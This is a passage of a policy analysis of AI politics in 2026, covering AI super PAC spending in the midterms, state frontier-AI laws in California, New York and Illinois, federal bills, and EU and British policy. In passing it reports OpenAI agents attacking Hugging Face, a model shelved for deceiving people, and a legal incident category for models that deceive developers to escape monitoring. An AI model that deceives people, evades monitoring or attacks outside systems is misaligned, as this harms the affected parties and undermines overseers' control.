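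Some of Bores's allies think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). His support did rise, but a candidate with at least $13 million of friendly advertising would expect that even without a backlash. Bores made a more modest claim, telling The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

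Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and whom Leading the Future had campaigned against, lost in Manhattan to Lasher, who also supported AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the act and backed a moratorium on building data centres, so the result was not a vote against regulation. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

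The defeat could still have frightened legislators elsewhere, since few of them would welcome $8 million of attacks. But on the same day Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah state Senate after openly criticising AI super PACs. Neither network entered many races as risky as the one in New York. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, and Public First had lost only with Bores. Most of the candidates they backed were incumbents, who usually win. Spending had less effect in open contests. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reports that the two industries mostly lost such contests there in March.

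### The November results

In the general election, Leading the Future moved its spending to safe seats. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million and still had $34 million in hand. Sledge calculates that just 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Campaign finance researchers told him that the super PAC networks had noticed how much the public disliked AI. Backing candidates who are certain to win still earns the networks a sympathetic hearing later, but it cannot intimidate politicians.

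Campaigns had also begun to attack opponents for their support from AI super PACs. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) records a Democratic advertisement in North Carolina that criticised the Republican Laurie Buckhout for such support. This reverses the Fairshake method, because money meant to protect a candidate is used against her.

South Carolina's Senate race was the main exception to the retreat. Two Leading the Future super PACs spent $4.8 million there on the Republican Darline Graham, nearly half of the roughly $10 million the network spent in the general election. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, described this as the work of an industry "desperate to maintain allies". Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

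Gage names nine Public First candidates. All four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans did. Leading the Future's results outside its safe seats split by party in the same way.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) won | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) lost |
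| Public First | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) won | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama) and Scott Singer (Florida) lost; Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) won |

Of these 13 candidates, every Democrat won and every Republican except Ricketts lost. Eight of the 13 were either Public First candidates who won or Leading the Future candidates who lost. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Ricketts had Public First's support even though his opponents ran advertisements accusing him of favouring tax giveaways to Meta.

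### Whether AI moved votes for Congress

Democrats won both chambers in a national swing far too large for AI money to explain. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that they won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Gage puts their House gains at more than 40 seats. AI super PACs had spent little or nothing on most of the seats that changed hands.

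Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include teachers' unions and AI workers, set out to punish politicians friendly to the AI industry, and they have the most impressive record. Their general election lists had 11 names in total, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both, so they targeted ten people, nine of them Republicans. All ten lost. A perfect record can be unremarkable in a year with a national swing against one party. If each of the nine Republicans had an 80 per cent chance of losing anyway (an invented figure), and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13 per cent of the time (0.8 to the ninth power). In practice it would happen more often, because a national swing affects all of a party's candidates at once.

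The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, also lost, and a swing towards Democrats cannot explain his defeat. But members of Congress lose for many reasons, and one race is not enough to separate the effect of AI from the others.

An NBC exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters could name several major factors, so the figure measures concern more than priority. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters called corruption, the cost of living and the war in Iran crucial or major factors, and they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. When Blue Rose Research ranked 39 issues earlier in the year, AI had risen faster than any other but still came 29th.

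Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies advertised on holding technology companies to account. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Campaigns usually test a message before spending heavily on it, so their own research probably showed some benefit. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, which the advertisements blamed on data centres and technology billionaires. Some candidates warned about the dangers of AI itself, but most of the advertisements could appeal to voters who did not want any limit on frontier models.

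Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, says this was not "the AI election" and that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local contests. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, similarly says AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Hashim's reading fits the results better, though Chow could be right about particular places. In South Carolina, for example, researchers could test Chow's claim by checking whether Graham lost more ground than other Republicans on the same ballot.

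Even that test would be flawed, because campaigns attack opponents over AI where they expect the attack to work. The parties have also begun to take different sides, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of party. Rouhandeh reports that on a *Newsweek* scale of views on data centres, from 1 for sceptics to 5 for enthusiasts, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The 41 local ballot measures are better evidence of opinion than any Senate race because they put data centres to voters without a party label.

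The congressional results support the narrower conclusion that industry money could not save the industry's favourite candidate in a hostile year, and that nobody visibly lost a seat for supporting AI regulation. A member of Congress who had feared becoming the next Bores has less reason to worry. Hashim expects members to fear industry super PACs less, and thinks this will help the AI bills awaiting the new Congress.

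Politicians may also conclude more from the election than the evidence supports. Two days after the vote, in the *Washington Examiner*, Trump's former press secretary urged Republicans to write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028 (Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). An electoral threat depends on what politicians believe voters will do, so if enough Republicans believe they lost seats because of AI, they may vote for restrictions even if they are wrong. Leading the Future, which ended the campaign with just over $20 million, says it will return in 2028 and will presumably try to change their minds.

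### A safety network funded by an AI company

Public First is an awkward ally for anyone who believes that citizens must force containment. Its best-known donor, Anthropic, builds frontier AI, and its supporters include employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic could also gain from the rules the network wants if it can meet them more easily than its rivals can. On this view, two parts of the AI industry argued with each other in the 2026 campaign while ordinary voters looked on.

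Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections. This safeguard is limited, because a non-profit that receives money for its educational work can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

Public First's defenders can point out that Anthropic gave $20 million of the more than $80 million the non-profit had raised by the end of June. It collected another $20 million of that total in the last ten days of the month, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. But Public First Action does not publish its donors' names, so outsiders cannot tell whether those donations came from thousands of worried people or a few very rich ones. The teachers' unions behind Guardrails Alliance have a better claim to speak for citizens, because their members can vote their leaders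 out.

The stronger reply is that advertising can amplify an electoral threat only if voters already care. Majorities wanted tighter rules before either network existed, and the industry's spending failed to change their minds. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s had no comparable way to finance candidates in dozens of districts, and its electoral threat disappeared in 1984. Refusing money from insiders would make a movement purer but would probably weaken it.

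The objection still matters for which policies the campaign money supports. Public First wants safeguards and binding rules for frontier developers, which is well short of the pause that marchers want, and Carson would give up state laws in exchange for a good enough federal one. Donors can change these demands, or stop giving, without consulting the voters whose concern makes the money effective.

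## What became binding law and what did not

Scott Wiener, one of the Democrats Public First backed for Congress in November 2026, wrote both of California's main bills to regulate frontier AI while he was a state senator. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and exactly a year later signed the second, SB 53, which required much less.

### California after the veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat of it, the attorney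 general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

Lawmakers softened the bill in August 2024 before passing it in both houses. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, criminal penalties for false safety statements, and the attorney general's power to sue a careless developer before any harm had occurred. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies then urged Newsom to sign, as did over 120 Hollywood figures. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

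Newsom appointed a group of experts instead, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for members about to vote, described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom approved the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes it as the first state law aimed directly at large generative AI systems.

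The main duties under SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and let employees report dangers without retaliation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

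SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework explaining whether and how it deals with catastrophic risk, and allows fines if the developer breaks it. The law does not set a standard for how safe a model has to be. It gives voluntary promises some legal force, but only until the developer changes them, which it can do as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons. A company that had promised to pause at some level of danger could withdraw the promise and then legally carry on.

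### What lawmakers cut

Amendments on 5 September 2025, just before the final votes, made 13 changes to SB 53 that removed much of its force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, was similarly weakened after both houses had passed it.

| Provision | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| California: outside audits | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
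| California: maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| California: revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| California: risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| New York: releasing an unreasonably risky model | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| New York: maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million |
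| New York: developers covered | Those with very high computing costs | Those with revenue above $500 million |

The most important loss for restraint was the New York prohibition, which would have made some releases illegal. The final law mainly requires developers to publish and report. Penalties also fell by 90 per cent in both states. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and the leading companies are far larger.

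One of California's September changes has received less attention. It narrowed the definition of "critical safety incident" by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. New York's final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, shows the effect. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, provided this happens outside a test and clearly increases catastrophic risk. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face alarmed legislators more than any other incident that summer, but it caused no reported deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage. Unless the agents had deceived OpenAI, the company probably did not have to report the attack under California's law, the only state reporting rule then in force.

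Industry groups still considered SB 53 too harsh. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told lawmakers that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Their better argument was that a small company can also build a dangerous model, as the example of China's DeepSeek suggested, and the governor's own experts had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Under SB 53, a developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million has to publish only a basic report on each model, although it must still report critical incidents. These lighter rules make sense for protecting start-ups but are hard to justify as a way to prevent catastrophe.

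The evidence that public pressure produced SB 53 is mixed. A second analysis from the California Legislature lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, so advocates as well as officials were behind it. But these are professional policy groups, and the bill did not need a mass march to pass. Anthropic supported it, writing that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. The New York legislature likewise found that the major developers had already adopted published frameworks as an industry best practice. Campaigners did not force the companies to do much that was new, but they helped to prevent them from quietly abandoning these practices, which is useful when competition tempts companies to disclose less.

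### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would rewrite it. Her approval memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says she signed "on the basis of this agreement". She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreed changes replaced thresholds based on computing costs with one based on revenue, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the result "narrower and less punitive" but still one of the most consequential state laws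 on AI safety.

Hochul signed the rewritten law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions largely follow California's, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some provisions a "marked departure". Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, rather than California's 15 days. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and the largest developers must pay its costs.

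New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement identifying the company, its owners and its contacts. Without a current statement on file, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The law does not make filing depend on whether the model is safe, so the requirement is closer to business registration than to drug approval. It might still make a licensing system easier to build later, because the office will know whom to regulate and will have its own funding.

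Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

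An official pre-signing version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audits would work. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor, who gets access to unredacted documents, reports on how well the developer has followed the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Skipping the audit could cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

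However, the audit checks a company's conduct against commitments the company wrote itself. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit's purpose as confirming that developers comply with "their own standards". A developer could therefore pass with a careless framework or fail with an ambitious one. Auditors may still discourage empty promises, since a company that knows an outsider will read its internal records has more reason to promise only what it can do.

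The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Capitol News Illinois photographed Pritzker signing it surrounded by lawmakers and advocates. The near-unanimous votes could reflect strong public demand or a bill that carried little political risk for legislators, and the votes alone don't show which. The sequence of state laws is better evidence that advocates can make progress by repeating a demand, since one state dropped audits in September 2025 and another required them ten months later. It also shows that a governor's amendments in one state don't determine what other states will require.

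Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Since developers sell the same models nationwide, Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice. Residents of the other 47 states may benefit from the published reports, but their attorneys general cannot enforce these laws. California and Illinois also bar their cities from regulating frontier models, even if those cities can refuse a data centre.

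### California's laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation posts, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a way to recognise independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state must open the register by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that California was creating its own auditing system before national and international standards were ready.

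The two laws regulate auditors more than developers. They cannot have been a response to Coxon, because legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025 and passed them by the end of August 2026. Newsom mentioned "concerns raised in recent incidents" when he signed, and nine days later he ordered officials to carry out the oversight law faster. Public alarm may therefore have affected the timetable, though it did not produce the bills.

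Organised pressure is easier to see in laws about jobs and children. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California's federation of labour unions sponsored SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom vetoed a similar bill in October 2025 but signed this one on 30 September 2026, over opposition from the state's chamber of commerce. He also signed SB 1119, which requires child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets families sue when a violation harms a child. None of the three frontier laws can be enforced this way. In New York and Illinois, for example, only officials can take a developer to court over a violation.

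These laws address two of the most common worries in polls, though neither law requires a developer to slow down. The sponsor of the union-backed bill had members in many legislators' districts, an advantage that Encode and its allies lacked when they promoted SB 53.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

Campaigners' clearest success in Congress was stopping a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI regulations. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, and the Senate's version tied it to federal money for broadband. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, hundreds of state legislators and many child safety groups objected.

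Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. She abandoned it a day later, when critics said it would still endanger children and artists, and proposed removing the ban. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The margin exaggerates how firmly senators felt. Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost, and the real contest was over Blackburn's compromise. Her change of mind is still some of the best evidence that outside pressure affected national AI policy, because the objections were public and came before the decision. They came mainly from state officials and groups concerned with children, not the pause movement. In Kriesi's terms, this was a reactive success because it prevented something new. It left the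 states free to pass the frontier laws that followed, but did not require developers to do anything.

It was also temporary. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to attach it to a defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", Mondaq reports. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. An executive order cannot overturn a state law, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to do so. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois went ahead the following summer. The order may still have encouraged states to keep their laws modest and similar, but governors were already asking for narrower bills before Trump signed it.

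### Federal bills

Members of Congress had no shortage of proposals in 2026. Neither chamber had passed any of the following by early December.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Type of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, draft of June 2026 | Published safety frameworks; up to $1 million a day for violations | Disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments | Disclosure and audit |
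| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Federal testing of advanced AI | Testing |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | A "kill switch"; government power to order a shutdown | Emergency shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | No superintelligence; a pause and then approval for other advanced AI | Ban, pause and prior approval |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page draft on 4 June. It follows state laws closely, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its penalty is much heavier and could reach $30 million for a violation lasting 30 days. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal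 programmes into law.

In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws.

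Carson has the stronger case if states would otherwise keep raising their demands, as Illinois did. If not, Trahan does, because a $1 million daily penalty in all 50 states is better than a small penalty in three. The three-year limit weakens Carson's objection only a little, because three years is a long time in AI.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and colleagues introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Its duties depend on the developer's size and include independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors again wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for the bill to include language on containing models and for a committee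 to take it up in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). As with Newsom's order, an incident gave legislators a reason to toughen or speed up an existing measure.

Trahan also defended her approach at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in September, saying her bill should "just be the start". The campaigners had attracted one of the most important legislators on the issue, but her bill would not impose a pause.

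Trump and the Republican leaders in Congress preferred to leave safety to the AI companies. In June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate". Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but was unsure whether it would gain any support. At the end of September, executives of the leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed self-regulation, about two weeks after several of them had called for a slowdown.

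### The bill to ban superintelligence

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September comes closest to what the pause movement wants. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt development of other highly advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could in some cases face up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

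After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it. The department would also work with diplomats on an international ban. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

The bill's definition of superintelligence has two parts, and the second could apply much earlier than the first, because a system might be able to cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks or engineered diseases while still being worse than people at many ordinary tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions.

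This may be both the most useful and the weakest part of the bill. Regulators can test whether a model deceives people or helps with weapons, but they would struggle to test whether it had surpassed all human thought. However, existing models can already deceive people, which was one of the problems reported with the model OpenAI shelved that month, so the ban, read literally, could apply to products that millions of people use. A workable law would have to specify how much deception is banned, in which circumstances, and who measures it.

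Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present path. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology, but it doesn't add votes in Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, called for a "more measured approach", though it praised the two sponsors.

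The bill had almost no chance in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Smith thinks the Democratic victories in November could lead to a federal standard. A disclosure law similar to the FRONTIER Act is much more likely than a ban, because it already has sponsors in both parties and would add little to what some states already require of the largest developers.

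### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is broader than any American law. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. When a model reaches that level, its developer must tell the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

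Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, which officials in the three American states were not given the power to do. But developers don't need permission before releasing a model, and the Act mostly doesn't apply to research until a product reaches the market. For models that were on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

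The delays affect a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act. That November, the Commission proposed moving the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal left the duties on frontier models in place.

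The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before anyone was marching for a pause, so public pressure cannot explain the Act's origin. Pressure may have affected the rules for frontier models, which legislators developed in 2023 while the open letters were in the news. But legislators were also reacting to ChatGPT, and late that year France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on these models with self-regulation.

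The AI Act is further evidence against the strong reading of Suleyman's claim, since a large binding law began without a citizens' movement. A defender could reply that Europe was mostly restraining foreign companies, much as American export controls restrained China. This is partly true, because nearly all the leading developers were American. France's attempt to weaken the rules, partly to protect its own company Mistral, shows how much harder it can be for governments to restrain their own companies.

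### Britain

Britain has no AI act, although Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the developers, so a company can go back on its promise of access without breaking the law.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on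 AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham expects international principles to come first.

Before he spoke, marchers had gathered outside his office and more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign. His language is close to the campaigners'. Their pressure has so far changed what the government says, but it has not placed any new legal duties on developers in London. By waiting for other countries, Britain also lets the United States and China influence when it acts, even though Parliament could make the institute's access compulsory without their agreement.

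International declarations, from the one signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the Paris Call of November 2026, carry no penalties.

### How many laws require what

As of 5 December 2026, two laws in force in the United States and Europe, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, placed specific safety duties on developers of frontier models.

| Requirement | In force on 5 December 2026 | Starting on 1 January 2027 |
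|---|---|---|
| A pause in development | None | None |
| Approval before release | None | None |
| Risk reduction, with a power to withdraw models | EU AI Act | None |
| Mainly disclosure and keeping to one's own framework | California | New York; Illinois, with audits from 2028 |

The only moratoria that American voters and legislators have put into binding law concern data centres, and those restrict buildings rather than models.

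China is an exception in requiring prior approval. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, officials decide which chatbots may launch, and their main concern is political content. No public campaign preceded the rules.

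## Why concern has converted weakly into law

By December 2026, large majorities of Americans had told pollsters for well over a year that they wanted AI developed slowly and carefully. Congress had still passed no law on frontier models, while voters in dozens of towns had restricted data centres. An explanation of why Congress didn't act is incomplete at best if it can't also account for the local restrictions.

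### How often majorities get their way

Part of the gap needs no explanation specific to AI, because American majorities often fail to get what they say they want. In the best-known study of this, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. They estimated support for each change among people on middle incomes and among the affluent, defined as those at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether it happened within four years.

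Taken alone, the views of middle-income people predicted policy quite well, but that effect almost vanished when Gilens and Page controlled for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. With those controls, a proposed policy change had about a 30 per cent chance of being adopted whether few or many middle-income people wanted it. The chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent as support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five.

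Critics doubt that the method can separate the influence of middle-income and affluent people, because the two groups mostly want the same things. Bashir (2015) tested the method on artificial data in which middle-income people had slightly more than half as much influence as the affluent. In over a fifth of the trials, it wrongly estimated middle-income influence at about zero. Gilens disputed the simulation in a 2016 reply.

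*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, counted how often affluent and middle-income people got the policy outcomes they wanted. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of the 1,779 proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time. Changes that only the affluent wanted happened 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for changes that only middle-income people wanted. The affluent therefore have a fairly small advantage.

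In the same data, proposals for change usually failed, which matters more for AI than the argument about the rich. Even when at least 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only 43 per cent of the time. An AI bill with that much support would have somewhat worse than even odds of becoming law within four years, if AI were a typical issue and Congress still worked as it did before 2002.

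State governments do little better. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), estimated opinion in every state on 39 policies, including abortion, health care and education. More public support made a policy more likely, but states followed the majority only about half the time, though more often on salient issues. A follow-up on seven health and immigration policies, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, found that the gap between opinion and policy had narrowed somewhat, and that states were more likely to move towards the majority when opinion was lopsided. Opinion on AI rules is lopsided in favor, but AI is not yet a very salient issue.

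Direct votes may help turn majority opinion into law. Matsusaka, in *Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy*, compared ten policies across all 50 states and found the majority's choice in force 59 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. The match was about 17 to 19 per cent higher in states that allow citizens' initiatives. Lax and Phillips did not find initiatives among the main influences on their larger set of policies, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

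Referendums also let researchers compare legislators with their own voters on the same law. Matsusaka (2024) took 32 laws in nine states where citizens can force such a vote, and compared 4,094 votes by legislators with majority opinion in their districts. Legislators had sided with the majority 66 per cent of the time, and the published version (Matsusaka 2025) gives the same figure. They may do better on ordinary bills, because people seldom petition against a law that nobody minds. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council went against the majority of voters, who reversed its rezonings for a data centre.

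### Low salience

Politicians can safely disappoint a majority that favours AI restraint if most of those people vote on other issues. Suppose that 3 per cent of voters choose a candidate because of AI, and that 80 per cent of them favour restraint. A candidate who supports restraint wins 2.4 per cent of the electorate from this group and an opponent who rejects it wins 0.6 per cent, which gives the first candidate an advantage of 1.8 percentage points. The other 97 per cent may also favour restraint, but they vote on prices or party. The advantage would therefore be the same whether 60 or 90 per cent of the electorate favoured restraint, as long as the group that votes on AI did not change.

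If salience triples, so that 9 per cent of voters choose a candidate based on AI, the gain rises to 5.4 points, enough to settle many competitive races. If both candidates take the same position, the gain is zero at any level of salience, because voters can't use the issue to choose between them. That would be fine for campaigners if both candidates supported restraint, but in 2026 half of American adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

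By the same calculation, industry money can deter a politician when salience is low. If supporting restraint provokes industry advertising that takes 2 points from a candidate, the gain of 1.8 points becomes a loss of 0.2. With salience tripled, the candidate would still have a net gain of 3.4 points.

Congress behaved in 2026 much as this theory predicts. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs. That measure concerned AI's effect on the cost of living, an issue voters ranked far above AI itself.

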